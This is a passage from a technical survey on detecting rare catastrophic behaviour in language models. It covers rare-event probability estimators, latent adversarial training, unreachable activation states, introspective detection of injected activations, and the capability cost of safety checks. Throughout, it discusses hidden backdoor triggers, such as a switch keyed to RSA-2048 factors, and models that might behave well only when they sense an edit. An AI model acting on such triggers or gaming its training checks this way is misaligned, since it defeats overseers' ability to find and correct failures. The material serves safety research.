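Wu and Hilton tested how well such estimates work when the distribution is known exactly. They used transformer language models with one, two and four layers, and eight artificial input distributions, including random Spanish tokens, Python code and hexadecimal characters. The rare event was a particular token becoming the model's top prediction. For each model and distribution, they ran 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) random inputs to find the true probabilities and selected 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could use the equivalent of only 2^16 (65,536) runs. With that budget, plain sampling would produce even the most common of these events less than once on average.

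Two of the methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution that makes the event more common and then corrects for the change. For example, if a trigger appears in one input in a million, a sampler might make it appear in one in ten and count each appearance as 1/100,000 of an event. One method raised the probability of individual tokens that pushed the model towards the target. The other changed a prompt one token at a time, as a known jailbreaking attack does, so it could exploit combinations of tokens.

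The other two methods extrapolate from ordinary activations without looking for a triggering input. Quadratic Logit Decomposition splits each activation vector into two uncorrelated parts and recombines parts from different inputs as if they were independent. About 65,000 activations yield 4.3 billion combinations, and the estimated probability is the proportion of these that would produce the target token. The combinations are pseudo-inputs because a given pair of parts may never occur together. The second method, a simpler baseline, fits a Gaussian to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score.

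Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p by

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

This formula gives a penalty of 6.7 to an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 to one ten times too high. Both importance sampling methods did better than Quadratic Logit Decomposition, which did better than the Gaussian baseline. The baseline barely improved on a well-chosen constant estimate. Searching token by token worked better on the smaller models, and searching for combinations worked better on the larger ones.

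The winning methods share the weakness of adversarial training, because they need to find inputs that trigger the event. Wu and Hilton point out that training a model to lower an importance sampling estimate is essentially adversarial training. They remain interested in extrapolation because it could work where search is infeasible. For example, suppose a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit code. Nobody can feasibly find an input with a given hash, but treating the hash as random gives a probability of 2^−256. The experiment included no such case. It also used only inputs with independent tokens and only single-token outputs, which developers could filter out if they were dangerous.

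The comparison also depended on how the scoring handled estimates of 0. A search that finds no trigger returns an estimate of 0, and the formula then gives an infinite loss. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's outputs with a curve fitted to the true probabilities. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) object that nobody would have those probabilities in practice. They repeated the experiment on the same models and distributions with a score that stays finite when the estimate is 0. The search methods often returned 0 for the rarest events, while Quadratic Logit Decomposition tended to overestimate probabilities, especially those of the rarest events.

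The paper's own method works with activations and divides a rare event into less rare steps. It starts with a population of activation vectors, keeps those that come closest to producing the target token, replaces the rest with varied copies of the ones it kept, and repeats. If it keeps a tenth of the vectors in each of eight rounds, the estimated probability is one in 100 million. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, this method beat all the others on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with Quadratic Logit Decomposition on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more, Quadratic Logit Decomposition did better because its errors were mostly overestimates.

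A safety check needs to err on the high side, but Quadratic Logit Decomposition isn't guaranteed to do so and has only tended to overestimate in tests on small models. Parulekar and Liu's method draws activations from a distribution fitted to real ones, so it is reliable only as far as the distribution fits well in the tails. They traced some severe underestimates, most visibly on hexadecimal strings, to a poor fit in the tails.

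### Competing with random sampling

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since turned to simpler networks and a more concrete goal. *Competing with sampling*, which describes ARC's progress in 2025, proposes a "matching sampling principle". Roughly, any network should have a short explanation of its structure that lets an algorithm estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does in the same time. The estimate must again be mechanistic, not a generalisation from samples. The explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. *Low probability estimation*, a talk about this work, describes the principle as a conjecture.

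Matching sampling in this sense does not by itself solve the problem of rare catastrophes. Suppose the true risk is one in a trillion and the algorithm has time for 10,000 runs. Sampling has an expected squared error of about 10^−16. An algorithm that always answers 0 has a squared error of 10^−24, so it easily meets the accuracy standard while missing the risk completely. The principle requires only matching sampling, but ARC believes that a structural method able to do so on every network would far outperform sampling on highly structured networks, such as trained ones. If a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, an algorithm that uses this independence can estimate the risk of 10^−18 from about three million samples instead of 10^18.

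By the end of 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had reported a method that competed with sampling for estimating the volume of the region where randomly chosen half-spaces overlap. It had also reported partial progress on two-layer networks with a trained second layer. In 2026, ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* presented an algorithm that estimates the average output of a multilayer perceptron (MLP) without running it. An MLP is a basic network that alternates between multiplying by weights and applying a function such as ReLU. Like the Gaussian method, the algorithm carries means and covariances from layer to layer, but it also tracks relationships among more than two neurons.

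ARC's paper *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) proves that, for a fixed depth and sufficient width, the algorithm reaches the same accuracy as sampling, but faster by a factor equal to the number of neurons per layer. In tests with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic, although it often took longer to run because ARC had not optimised the code for the hardware. The advantage was larger for rare events. With about as much arithmetic as N samples require, the algorithm sometimes estimated probabilities of 1/(100N) to within 30%, where sampling would almost always return 0. The paper also discusses what these results imply for training when rare events dominate the loss. ARC trained a small network directly on the algorithm's estimates, but this worked no better than ordinary training.

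All of this applies to networks with random weights. The proof bounds the average error over those weights, so the error on a particular network, such as one produced by training, could be larger. ARC expects that relationships its algorithm ignores could become much more important in a trained network. It hopes to give the algorithm "advice" about which relationships to track, updated at every training step, but considers this much harder than the random case. The centre's executive director writes in *Returning to ARC* that the wider plan to explain neural networks and correct misalignment in this way is an ambitious bet.

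## Internal states that no input can produce

In latent adversarial training, the pseudo-input is a set of internal activations, which the adversary edits while the network runs.

*Latent Adversarial Training* calls the model in training the Agent and the adversary the Surgeon. The Agent processes an ordinary input. The Surgeon reads the resulting activations and searches for a change to them, such as adding 5 to a particular neuron, that makes the Agent's output as bad as possible. The developers then hold that change fixed and adjust the Agent's weights so that it behaves well anyway. Jermyn compares the changes to intrusive thoughts. The Surgeon can put the idea of hurting people into a harmless conversation, and training should teach the Agent not to act on it.

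The Surgeon could follow the gradient of the loss with respect to each activation, or try random changes and keep the most damaging ones. Jermyn preferred simple searches like these to a large neural network, because the network might have its own goal and use its edits to train the Agent to share that goal.

### Why the edits need limits

A Surgeon that can change activations without limit can always make the model produce forbidden output. Suppose developers want a language model never to output the word "kill". The last layer turns activations into a score for each word, so the Surgeon can push the final activations towards "kill" until that word has the highest score. This works on any model with the word in its vocabulary, so safe and dangerous models receive the same penalty.

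Jermyn therefore proposed barring the Surgeon from the last few layers, letting it change no more than about 10% of the activations in a layer, and capping the size of each change. He expected developers to find suitable limits by experimenting on small models, because it is easy to spot when a Surgeon has too much freedom, as the Agent keeps failing. But limits that are too tight produce no such sign, because a Surgeon that cannot reach a dangerous state fails just as it would if training had succeeded.

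Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, express the size limit as a formula. Let f be the layers before the edit, g the layers after it, δ the edit and y the desired output. For each training input x, the model's loss is

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(g(f(x) + δ), y).

The permitted states form a ball of radius ε around f(x). The team also clips edited activations to the range found in the current training batch, to keep them out of irrelevant parts of the space. Its goal is good behaviour on real inputs that the developers didn't foresee, rather than defence against an attacker who can edit activations. It sees the unreachable states as an advantage because they may expose failures that a search over inputs would miss.

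Later projects have set different limits. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) uses a radius of 2 at four points between 20% and 90% of the way through the network. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses a radius of 6 at the embedding (the layer that turns tokens into vectors) and three later layers. The radius limits how far the adversary can move the activations, but choosing one doesn't establish how far a new prompt's activations may lie from those seen in training.

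### A switch out of reach

A commenter on *Latent Adversarial Training* described a case in which a cap on each edit defeats the method. Suppose one activation stays near 0 unless the model has seen the factors of RSA-2048, in which case it jumps to 100, and the model misbehaves when this activation exceeds 50. A Surgeon that can add at most 5 to any neuron cannot push the activation past 50 directly. It could make small changes to the many neurons that feed into the activation, but if the only changes that work are those that encode the factors, finding them is as hard as factoring the number.

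The commenter suggested an overall budget, which the Surgeon could use for one large edit or many small ones. A budget of 100 would be enough for this switch, but not for one with a threshold of 1,000.

Jermyn replied that the cap should depend on the network's weights. If inputs and weights are at most 1 in size and each layer has N neurons, a layer can multiply the largest activation by at most N, so after d layers no activation exceeds N^d. This is a crude form of interval propagation. A cap of N^d would let the Surgeon set the switch to any value that a real input could give it. But with three layers of 1,000 neurons, the cap is a billion, and a Surgeon that can add a billion to a neuron can probably wreck any model.

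He also proposed a tighter cap, based on the product of the layers' largest eigenvalues. This would not be sound in general. For example, a layer that turns (a, b) into (10b, 0) has no eigenvalue except 0, yet it turns (0, 1) into (10, 0). A sound version would use the largest singular values, which measure the most each layer can stretch a vector. Jermyn also liked the idea of penalizing the Surgeon for the size of its edits. The Surgeon could then flip a distant switch if the damage outweighed the penalty, but the developers would still have to set the penalty low enough.

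### A disc over the reachable states

The |x| network from earlier shows which states a ball of edits includes and leaves out. Its reachable states form an L with arms of length 1 along the horizontal h1 axis and the vertical h2 axis. Suppose the only training input is x = 0.5, which produces the point (0.5, 0), and the adversary can move this point by up to 0.4. The permitted states then fill a disc of radius 0.4 around (0.5, 0).

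Most points in the disc are not on the L. For example, the disc contains (0.5, 0.3), which would require x to be both positive and negative. The disc also leaves out the whole vertical arm of the L, including (0, 0.8), which the input −0.8 produces.

Two models that share these neurons show that checking the whole disc is both unsound and conservative. The first behaves catastrophically when h2 exceeds 0.7. It is dangerous, but it passes the check because h2 never exceeds 0.4 in the disc. The second behaves catastrophically when both neurons exceed 0.2. No input produces such a state, so the model is safe, but it fails the check because the disc contains states such as (0.5, 0.3). If a single model contained both rules, training could remove the harmless rule and leave the dangerous one.

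A larger disc fixes the first problem but worsens the second. The radius must be about 1.12 to cover the end of the vertical arm. The corner (1, 1) is exactly as far from the centre, so the larger disc also includes that corner, which is the state that made interval propagation reject the safe |x| network.

Adding −0.5 to the training data would add a second disc around (0, 0.5), which covers (0, 0.8). This helps only if developers know which inputs are missing. Clipping solves neither problem. With both inputs in a batch, it keeps each neuron between 0 and 0.5, which excludes (0, 0.8) again but still allows unreachable states such as (0.3, 0.3).

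*Enhancing safety alignment in LLMs via realistic latent adversarial training*, a student project description from the University of Oxford, argues that current methods, which use balls around known harmful prompts, waste capacity on states that no prompt can produce and exclude states that new attacks might produce. It proposes restricting the adversary to states that some valid prompt produces.

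Strictly limiting the adversary to internal states that some input can produce would bring back the original difficulty. The factoring switch is on in such a state only if the input contains the factors, so the adversary would again have to factor RSA-2048. A looser restriction could keep the search easy. For instance, *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) suggests that it may be best to edit only the activations at the prompt's tokens, because the prompt is what an attacker controls.

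Earlier methods elicit only one kind of harmful reply from each prompt. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) learns several directions for editing the internal states, so that the same prompt elicits different kinds. This widens the range of behaviours in training, but the edited states may still not cover those that unfamiliar prompts produce.

### How edited states differ from real ones

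Researchers often steer a language model by adding a fixed vector to its activations. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that the resulting state almost surely matches no prompt. The distance between a steered state and the state a given prompt naturally produces is a smooth function of the network's weights, of a type that is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with probability zero. The paper shows that the distance isn't zero everywhere, so a match with that prompt has probability zero. Since prompts can be listed one by one, a match with any of them also has probability zero. Even if someone picks a vector that forces a match at one token, the states almost surely differ at the next.

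The theorem covers only exact matches, which limits its implications for training. A ball contains a continuum of states, so nearly all of them would match no prompt even if each lay a millionth of a unit from a state that a prompt does produce, with the same behaviour. Mishra and colleagues leave for future work the question of how close these states are to ones that prompts produce. They also ignore the rounding of activations in their proof, although a test on a model with 4-bit weights gave similar results.

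Their experiments suggest that the differences can be large. On three small models, an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations worked on natural states but failed at the first token on steered ones. In another test, one model was given prompts containing up to 64 examples of compliance with harmful requests. As the number of examples grew, the model complied more often, but its activations moved further from the steered ones. A real attack can therefore produce the same behaviour through different internal states, so training against the steered states may not protect against the attack.

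*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice et al., 2026) compared real activations with artificial ones drawn from a Gaussian distribution with the same means and covariances. Over a few layers, real activation vectors usually grew slightly longer, whereas artificial ones often shrank. In the best layers of three models, ranking vectors by this change in length alone placed a random real vector above a random artificial one 96.5% to 99.7% of the time. A Gaussian can therefore match the means and covariances of real activations even when the network processes most of its samples differently from real ones.

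As the artificial vectors passed through more layers, their growth became closer to that of real vectors, which the team interprets as error correction. Later layers might therefore correct some unreachable states before they affect the output, which could make a penalty on those states less conservative than the geometry suggests.

### The dilemma for probability estimates

Unreachable states cause a different problem when developers want to estimate a probability. One example from ARC is the network mentioned earlier that computes the same scrambled yes-or-no function in two successive layers and compares the answers. They always agree, but a layer-by-layer method estimates the chance of agreement at 0.5. ARC's remedy is to recognise that both layers do the same computation and to represent its result as a single coin flip, which gives the correct answer of 1. This requires a description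 of all the layers together, and ARC argues that any such description faces a dilemma:

1. The estimator uses a probability distribution over complete sets of activations, with a value for every neuron in the network.
2. Either every set with positive probability is one that some input produces, or some of the sets are unreachable.
3. If all the sets are reachable, the estimate is the exact failure rate for some distribution of inputs. It can be above zero only if a failing input exists.
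4. For some networks, it is computationally hard to determine whether a failing input exists.
5. If some of the sets are unreachable, a network can check its activations for the inconsistency. Real inputs always pass the check, but the estimator gives it some chance of failing.

For the case in which all sets are reachable, ARC imagines a function f with N possible inputs. There is a 50% chance that f is 0 on all of them and a 50% chance that it is 1 on exactly one, and telling which is computationally hard. If an output of 1 is a catastrophe, a reasonable estimate of the risk on a random input is

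½ × 0 + ½ × 1/N = 1/(2N).

An estimator that uses only reachable states cannot reliably give this answer. Any estimate above zero would show that a failing input exists, which the estimator cannot feasibly determine, so it must generally answer 0. This is right half the time, but in the other half a model with a hidden trigger gets no penalty, just as the factoring rule gets none in ordinary adversarial training. The answer 0 also has an average squared error of 1/(2N²), twice that of the answer 1/(2N).

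Allowing unreachable states can cause much larger errors. Suppose a network makes forty comparisons like the one above, each with a different scrambled function, and behaves catastrophically if all forty succeed. The comparisons always succeed, so the network behaves catastrophically on every input. But an estimator that treats each result as an independent coin flip puts the risk at 2^−40, or about one in a trillion. If the network instead behaves catastrophically when any comparison fails, it is safe on every input, but the estimated risk is almost 100%.

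An estimator that recognises repeated computations would handle both networks correctly. ARC's argument assumes only that some network could check for whatever inconsistency the estimator still misses. This is a worst-case argument, so it doesn't show that trained networks contain such checks. But training a network to lower its estimated risk favours any change that lowers the estimate, which could include adding a check that only unreachable states fail.

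### Why outer bounds survive

Outer bounds remain sound despite the dilemma, because adding unreachable states to a set removes none of the reachable ones, so the worst score in the set cannot fall. An estimator, however, can underestimate the true risk. Probabilities must add up to 1, so any probability it assigns to unreachable states leaves less for reachable ones.

An outer bound contains the state in which all forty comparisons succeed, so the check correctly rejects a network that misbehaves in that state. A loose outer bound also contains states in which a comparison fails, so the check may reject a safe network that would misbehave if any comparison failed. Similarly, a verifier that cannot rule out a failing input rejects f, even when f is always 0. A ball of edits around training activations can leave out reachable states, so it is not an outer bound.

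### Estimates without a distribution

ARC suggests avoiding the dilemma by replacing the distribution with some of its moments, such as the averages of activations and of their products. These moments are allowed to be inconsistent, meaning that no distribution could have all of them, as long as the estimator has not detected a specific inconsistency.

Such an estimator can record an average of 1/(2N) for f. The true average over all N inputs is either 0 or 1/N, so the recorded value is wrong, but nobody can feasibly tell whether it is too high or too low.

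For the repeated function, call the two answers a and b. Each is 0 or 1, with an average of ½. The probability that they agree is

1 − E[a] − E[b] + 2E[ab] = 2E[ab],

where E means the average. If the estimator assumes independence, E[ab] is ¼ and the estimate is 0.5. Once it recognises that a and b are always equal, ab equals a, so E[ab] is ½ and the estimate is 1. Correcting one moment is enough, and the estimator needs no list of reachable states.

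ARC cites sum-of-squares methods as an example of how this might look. In the earlier case of the three switches, a proof gave a valid upper limit even though it had to allow for averages that no real distribution could have. But that limit came from the worst set of averages that passed the proof's tests, whereas ARC wants a single best guess. A best guess can be too low, so changing the representation doesn't by itself restore soundness.

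### Whether models detect edits

A model that can tell edited activations from natural ones could pass latent adversarial training by behaving well only when it detects an edit. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 test whether language models can tell the two apart.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told Claude models that researchers might inject a "thought" into their activations, then added a vector for a concept such as "dust" and asked whether they detected anything. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. The production models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Random vectors had to be stronger, and Opus 4.1 noticed them in only nine of 100 trials. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable.

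A model's reports may understate what its activations contain. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues found signs of detection inside a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model even though it usually denied any injection. When they added a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that removing an internal direction associated with refusals raised a Gemma model's detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% and its false alarm rate from zero to 7.3%. It traces detection to features in the layers just after the injection. These features suppress later ones that would otherwise produce the answer "no".

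Easier questions also raise the success rate. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and Kitts (2026) disturbed a model's activations at one sentence and asked the model to identify that sentence in a multiple-choice question. They used dropout, which randomly sets activations to zero, and Gaussian noise, which adds random numbers to them. All eight models could locate both kinds of disturbance, often with perfect accuracy.

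Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question whether models detect edits specifically. They added a condition in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept. Four open-weight models often mistook this for an edit, even when told to distinguish the two, so they may only register that something is unusual. This weakens the case for introspection more than it weakens the concern about training, because a model can escape the penalty just by reacting differently to unusual states. But such a model would also behave well on real prompts that produce unusual states, so its bad behaviour would survive on fewer real prompts than if it could recognise edits specifically.

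Detection also doesn't guarantee that the model resists an edit. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained seven models to report injected concepts. The best model detected 95.5% of them, with no false alarms on clean inputs. However, the models mostly missed vectors that pointed in very different directions from those used in training. In the five models tested for resistance, detection training raised the success rate of steering towards wrong answers by 4 to 25 percentage points. The team thinks that the internal signal behind the report doesn't counteract the edit.

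Some edits may undermine the model's ability to check itself. In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026), an edit changes what the model represents as its current request. The model then defends the false request, and asking it to check doesn't help because the check relies on the edited representation.

These results don't show how a model would respond to latent adversarial training, because Fonseca Rivera and Africa rewarded their models for reporting edits, not for behaving well under them. Latent adversarial training rewards good behaviour under edits, so it could create the link between detection and behaviour that their models lacked.

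## When a penalty on impossible cases costs real capability

A catastrophe check that covers more than the real inputs rejects some models that are safe on every real input. This matters little if an equally capable model passes, so the loss in capability depends on how capable the remaining models are.

### The definition

Let V(M) be the performance of model M on real inputs, and suppose that developers choose M from a fixed class, such as all networks with a certain architecture. Let best(P) be the highest V among the models in the class that pass the check on the whole pseudo-input set P, and let best(∅) be the highest V when there is no check. The capability cost of P is

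cost(P) = best(∅) − best(P).

Enlarging the set cannot lower this cost. If Q contains every member of P, every model that passes on Q also passes on P. The best model for Q is therefore also available for P, so best(Q) ≤ best(P) and cost(Q) ≥ cost(P).

Suppose the class contains three models. Model A scores 95 but behaves catastrophically on a real input. Model B scores 93 and is safe on all real inputs, but it fails on an impossible pseudo-input. Model C scores 88 and is safe on every real input and pseudo-input. Requiring safety on real inputs lowers the best available score by 2 points, and also requiring it on the impossible pseudo-input lowers the score by another 5. Christiano's claim that acceptability makes a hard task only slightly harder concerns the 2-point drop.

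### Repairing a model for free

Developers lose no capability by penalizing failures on impossible pseudo-inputs if training finds a repaired version of model B. The repaired model must pass on every impossible pseudo-input and do exactly what B does on every real input, and the class must contain such a model.

It is easy to remove a failure on impossible cases without losing capability when a separate part of the model causes the failure. One model in the previous section shared its neurons with the |x| network and had a rule that made it behave catastrophically when both neurons exceeded 0.2, which no input can cause. Developers can delete that rule without changing the model's output for any real input.

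A repair can fail for three reasons:

- **Shared observation.** The model receives the same information in the impossible case as in a real one, so it cannot treat them differently.
- **Shared computation.** The model has enough information, but every network in the class that passes the check does worse on real inputs.
- **Harder optimisation.** The class contains a repaired model, but training doesn't find it.

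A penalty on impossible cases reduces real capability only when the available information rules out a repair, the class of networks rules one out, or training fails to find one that exists.

### Shared observation

Suppose a controller opens a dam's floodgates when it receives an authenticated order, meaning one with a valid digital signature. Opening them for an impostor would be catastrophic, because nobody would have warned the people downstream. If the authentication is sound, only the operator can produce a valid signature. The developers nevertheless include "an authenticated order from an impostor" in the pseudo-input set.

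The controller receives the same signed message in both cases. If it opens the gates for the operator, it would also open them for the impostor, so it can pass only by never opening them. A larger network or longer training would not change this. If performance is the share of the operator's orders that the controller carries out, one impossible pseudo-input has raised the loss of capability from 0 to 100%.

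The same reasoning gives a general formula. Let o be an observation, p(o) the frequency with which it occurs in reality, and v(o, a) the average value of taking action a after observing o. Let A_X(o) be the actions that are acceptable in every real situation that looks like o, and A_P(o) the actions that are acceptable in every pseudo-input that looks like o. If P covers all real situations and the model can be any function of its observations, the impossible cases cost

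Σ p(o) × [max of v(o, a) over A_X(o) − max of v(o, a) over A_P(o)],

where the sum runs over all observations. An observation that never occurs contributes nothing, because p(o) is 0. Nor does one whose best action remains acceptable in the impossible cases. But if an observation makes up 5% of real inputs, and the impossible cases rule out an action worth 10 and leave one worth 4, the cost is 0.05 × 6 = 0.3.

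Pseudo-inputs that are descriptions can easily reduce a model's capability, because a description can include facts that the model never observes. Suppose one pseudo-input describes a request for a pancake recipe in a world where somebody has arranged for the word "flour" to set off a bomb. The model must then leave that word out of every pancake recipe. If there is a similar pseudo-input for every word, the model cannot answer at all.

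Developers can reduce the loss of capability by giving the model more information. Suppose the dam controller can also read the water level, and that opening the gates is right whenever the reservoir is about to overflow, no matter who sent the order. If 60% of the operator's orders arrive at such times, the capability loss falls from 100% to 40%. Adding a second signature would not help if the set of pseudo-inputs also included orders from impostors who can forge both signatures.

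### Shared computation

The |x| network outputs y = h1 + h2, and any output above 1.5 is catastrophic. Suppose training can change only the two output weights, so that y = w1h1 + w2h2, and the network should still compute |x| for inputs between −1 and 1. Interval propagation allows h1 and h2 both to be 1, so with positive weights its upper limit on y is w1 + w2. The network passes only if w1 + w2 is at most 1.5.

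On real inputs, the network outputs w1 at x = 1 and w2 at x = −1, and both should be 1. The two shortfalls, 1 − w1 and 1 − w2, add up to at least 0.5, so the larger is at least 0.25. Setting both weights to 0.75 achieves this minimum, and a negative weight would increase the error. If the check covered only reachable states, weights of 1 would pass and the error would be 0, so including the unreachable states adds 0.25 to the error.

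The penalty reduces capability here because the same two weights determine both the outputs for real inputs and the output in the impossible state (1, 1). The activations are enough to distinguish that state from real ones, since no real input turns both neurons on.

The worst error can grow with the number of neurons. Suppose 100 neurons range from 0 to 1, only one is ever on at a time, and each should be able to raise the output to 1 on its own. Their weights must still add up to at most 1.5, so at least one weight is 0.015 or less, and the worst error is at least 0.985.

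How much capability the penalty removes also depends on what else training can change. If training can add a constant to the output of the |x| network, the lowest possible worst-case error falls from 0.25 to about 0.17, with weights of ⅔ and a constant of ⅙. If it can add the clipping neuron described earlier, which caps the output at 1, the error falls to 0.

### What larger networks can recover

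The clipping neuron is a simple case of a general result. In *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019) proved that for any continuous function f on a closed and bounded set of inputs, and any error δ above 0, there is a ReLU network whose output is within δ of f at every input. The ReLU network's interval bounds are also within δ of the true minimum and maximum of f on every box of inputs (a set defined by a range for each input).

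The earlier results showed that a loose relaxation can fail badly on a given network. This result instead concerns whether some other network computes nearly the same function and passes, which is what the loss of capability depends on. Baader and colleagues illustrate the difference with two networks that compute the same function but have different interval bounds, like the |x| network with and without its clipping neuron.

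The proof cuts the function's range into thin horizontal slices and builds a small network for each. Clipping neurons keep each small network's contribution between 0 and the height of its slice, so interval propagation cannot overestimate it by more than that height. For any box, at most four slices contribute to the error, so thinner slices make the total error smaller.

The theorem guarantees only that such a network exists. The construction lays a grid over the input space, so the network could be too large to build for inputs such as images. Baader and colleagues do not determine how large the network must be or how hard it is to find by training. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020) extends the theorem to other activation functions.

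### Approximate and exact bounds

A later theorem appears to contradict this one. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) proves that interval propagation fails for every ReLU network on a task with only three points. The network must give a negative output at −2, a positive one at 0 and a negative one at 2. Neighboring points are 2 apart, so the output should keep the right sign within any radius r below 1 of each point, and interval propagation must prove that it does.

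A ReLU network can get every sign right, since it can compute 1 − |x|. Any continuous function with the right signs must equal 0 at −1 and 1, where the sign changes. Mirman and colleagues showed that if a ReLU network gives the same output at two inputs, the interval bounds for some range strictly between them include that output. For a network with the right signs, the bounds for some range strictly between −1 and 1 therefore include 0, so interval propagation cannot prove that the outputs on that range are positive, even though they all are.

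The two theorems are compatible because only the 2019 theorem allows a small error. On the range from −r to r, the lowest value of 1 − |x| is 1 − r. The simple network 1 − h1 − h2 has a lower interval bound of 1 − 2r, which is positive only for r below 0.5. The 2019 theorem guarantees a network with a lower bound of at least 1 − r − δ, which is positive for every r below 1 − δ. If δ is 0.01, one network has a positive bound for every radius below 0.99. A more elaborate network can raise that limit to 0.999, but no network has a positive bound for every radius below 1.

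Exactness matters only when acceptable behaviour comes arbitrarily close to the threshold. If a safe model's outputs stay below the threshold by a fixed margin, a network with δ smaller than that margin can pass with almost the same outputs. A large enough network can then avoid almost all the capability loss from shared computation, unless training must also leave part of the network unchanged.

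A network's depth matters as well as its size. Mirman and colleagues considered points spaced 2 apart on a line, with alternating labels, and required interval propagation to prove the right label up to a distance α from each point. No network with one hidden layer can do this for ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more points (⌈ ⌉ means rounding up), however many neurons the layer has. It therefore becomes impossible at nine points for α = 0.5 and at 25 for α = 0.1. A network with one hidden layer can still classify the points correctly, but its slope must change each time the label changes, and interval propagation adds up the sizes of slopes that actually cancel.

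Tighter relaxations can give exact bounds for some functions where intervals cannot. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) showed in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* that the triangle relaxation can give exact bounds for any convex function of one input made of finitely many straight pieces, such as |x|, if the network is chosen suitably. Joint bounds on several neurons can do the same for functions that aren't convex. But no relaxation that treats neurons separately gives exact bounds for the larger of two inputs, x1 and x2, whichever finite ReLU network computes it. The exact bounds are easy to find by other means, because this function is smallest when both inputs are at their lowest and largest when both are at their highest.

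### Harder optimisation

Even if the class contains a good network that passes, training can settle on a worse one. Suppose the |x| network has a clipping neuron with an adjustable level c, so that it outputs c − ReLU(c − y), the smaller of c and y. Interval propagation then gives an upper limit of the smaller of c and w1 + w2.

Training starts with both weights at 1 and c at 3, so the limit is 2 and the network fails the check. A small change in c affects neither the limit nor any real output, so gradient descent does not change c. Lowering either weight reduces the limit, so if the penalty is strong enough, training lowers both weights to 0.75 and ends with a worst-case error of 0.25. Keeping both weights at 1 and lowering c to 1.5 would have passed the check with no error.

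The outcome depends on where c starts. If c had started at 1.8, the limit would have been 1.8, and a small reduction in c would have lowered the limit. Gradient descent would then have reduced c to 1.5 without changing the weights.

The developers still lose this accuracy, although the formal definition doesn't count it as part of the capability cost because the better network was in the class. The proof that enlarging the set never reduces the capability cost also applies only to the best models in the class, not to the ones that training finds. Training can even find a better model with a larger set if its penalty is easier to optimise. This may be why loose interval bounds have often produced better networks than tighter relaxations. Baader and colleagues (2023) suggest that tighter relaxations could produce better networks if researchers overcame the optimisation difficulties.

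The 2019 theorem implies that if developers have an accurate, robust network but cannot find an equally accurate one that passes an interval check, then either the networks they tried were too small or the optimiser failed. If the networks were too small, a larger one may help with shared computation. If the optimiser failed, a different starting point or training schedule may help. There may still be no quick way to convert a good network into one that passes. According to Mirman and colleagues, earlier work showed that translating arbitrary networks into a form that interval analysis can handle is NP-hard.

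Neither remedy helps with the dam. The interval theorems approximate a function of the network's input, and no such function can distinguish the impostor's order from the operator's, because the two orders are the same input.

### Whether declining is cheap

Christiano's argument that the penalty reduces capability only slightly depends partly on counting inaction as acceptable, so that an unsure model can decline. This guarantees that at least one model passes, but that model may be one that always declines, like the dam controller that never opens the gates. The loss of capability is small only if the model declines few real requests or loses little by declining them.

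Redwood Research's story filter loses little capability. As Ziegler explained to Filan, the generator can keep drawing continuations until the classifier accepts one. If the classifier rejects a quarter of them at random, this takes 1.33 draws on average, so the main drawback is a third more computation. Redrawing works because many continuations would serve equally well.

When there is no substitute for the right answer, the model should rarely abstain. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) proved that this is possible for some classification problems. Its algorithm receives labelled training examples from a distribution D and unlabelled test examples that an adversary may have chosen without restriction. It produces a classifier that makes few errors on the test examples and rarely abstains on examples from D, even if the adversary has unlimited computing power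 and full knowledge of the system.

The guarantee covers classes of rules with bounded VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that the rules in a class can label in every possible way. For example, the class of rules that answer "yes" inside some range of numbers and "no" outside it has a VC dimension of 2. A range can pick out any subset of two points, but it cannot include the outer two of three points without the middle one.

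Abstention can help with such ranges. Suppose the lowest and highest "yes" examples are 0.2 and 0.8, and the nearest "no" examples on either side are 0.1 and 0.9. Every range that fits the data gives the same answers except between 0.1 and 0.2 and between 0.8 and 0.9. A classifier that abstains only in those two gaps never makes a mistake, whatever inputs the adversary chooses. With 1,000 training examples, the gaps would typically contain about 0.4% of the distribution. But if the training data contained no "yes" examples, a short range could lie between almost any two "no" examples, so the method would have to abstain almost everywhere. Goldwasser and colleagues report that before their work there were no nontrivial guarantees even for such ranges when the training and test distributions could be arbitrary.

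Their result supports Christiano's claim for familiar inputs, but abstention could still greatly reduce capability on unfamiliar ones. The low abstention rate applies to examples from D, so the classifier could abstain on most real inputs if deployment differed greatly from training. A low error rate is also weaker than soundness, because any remaining error might be catastrophic. Finally, a rule in the class determines the right answer from the example alone, but in the dam case the right answer depends on who sent the order.

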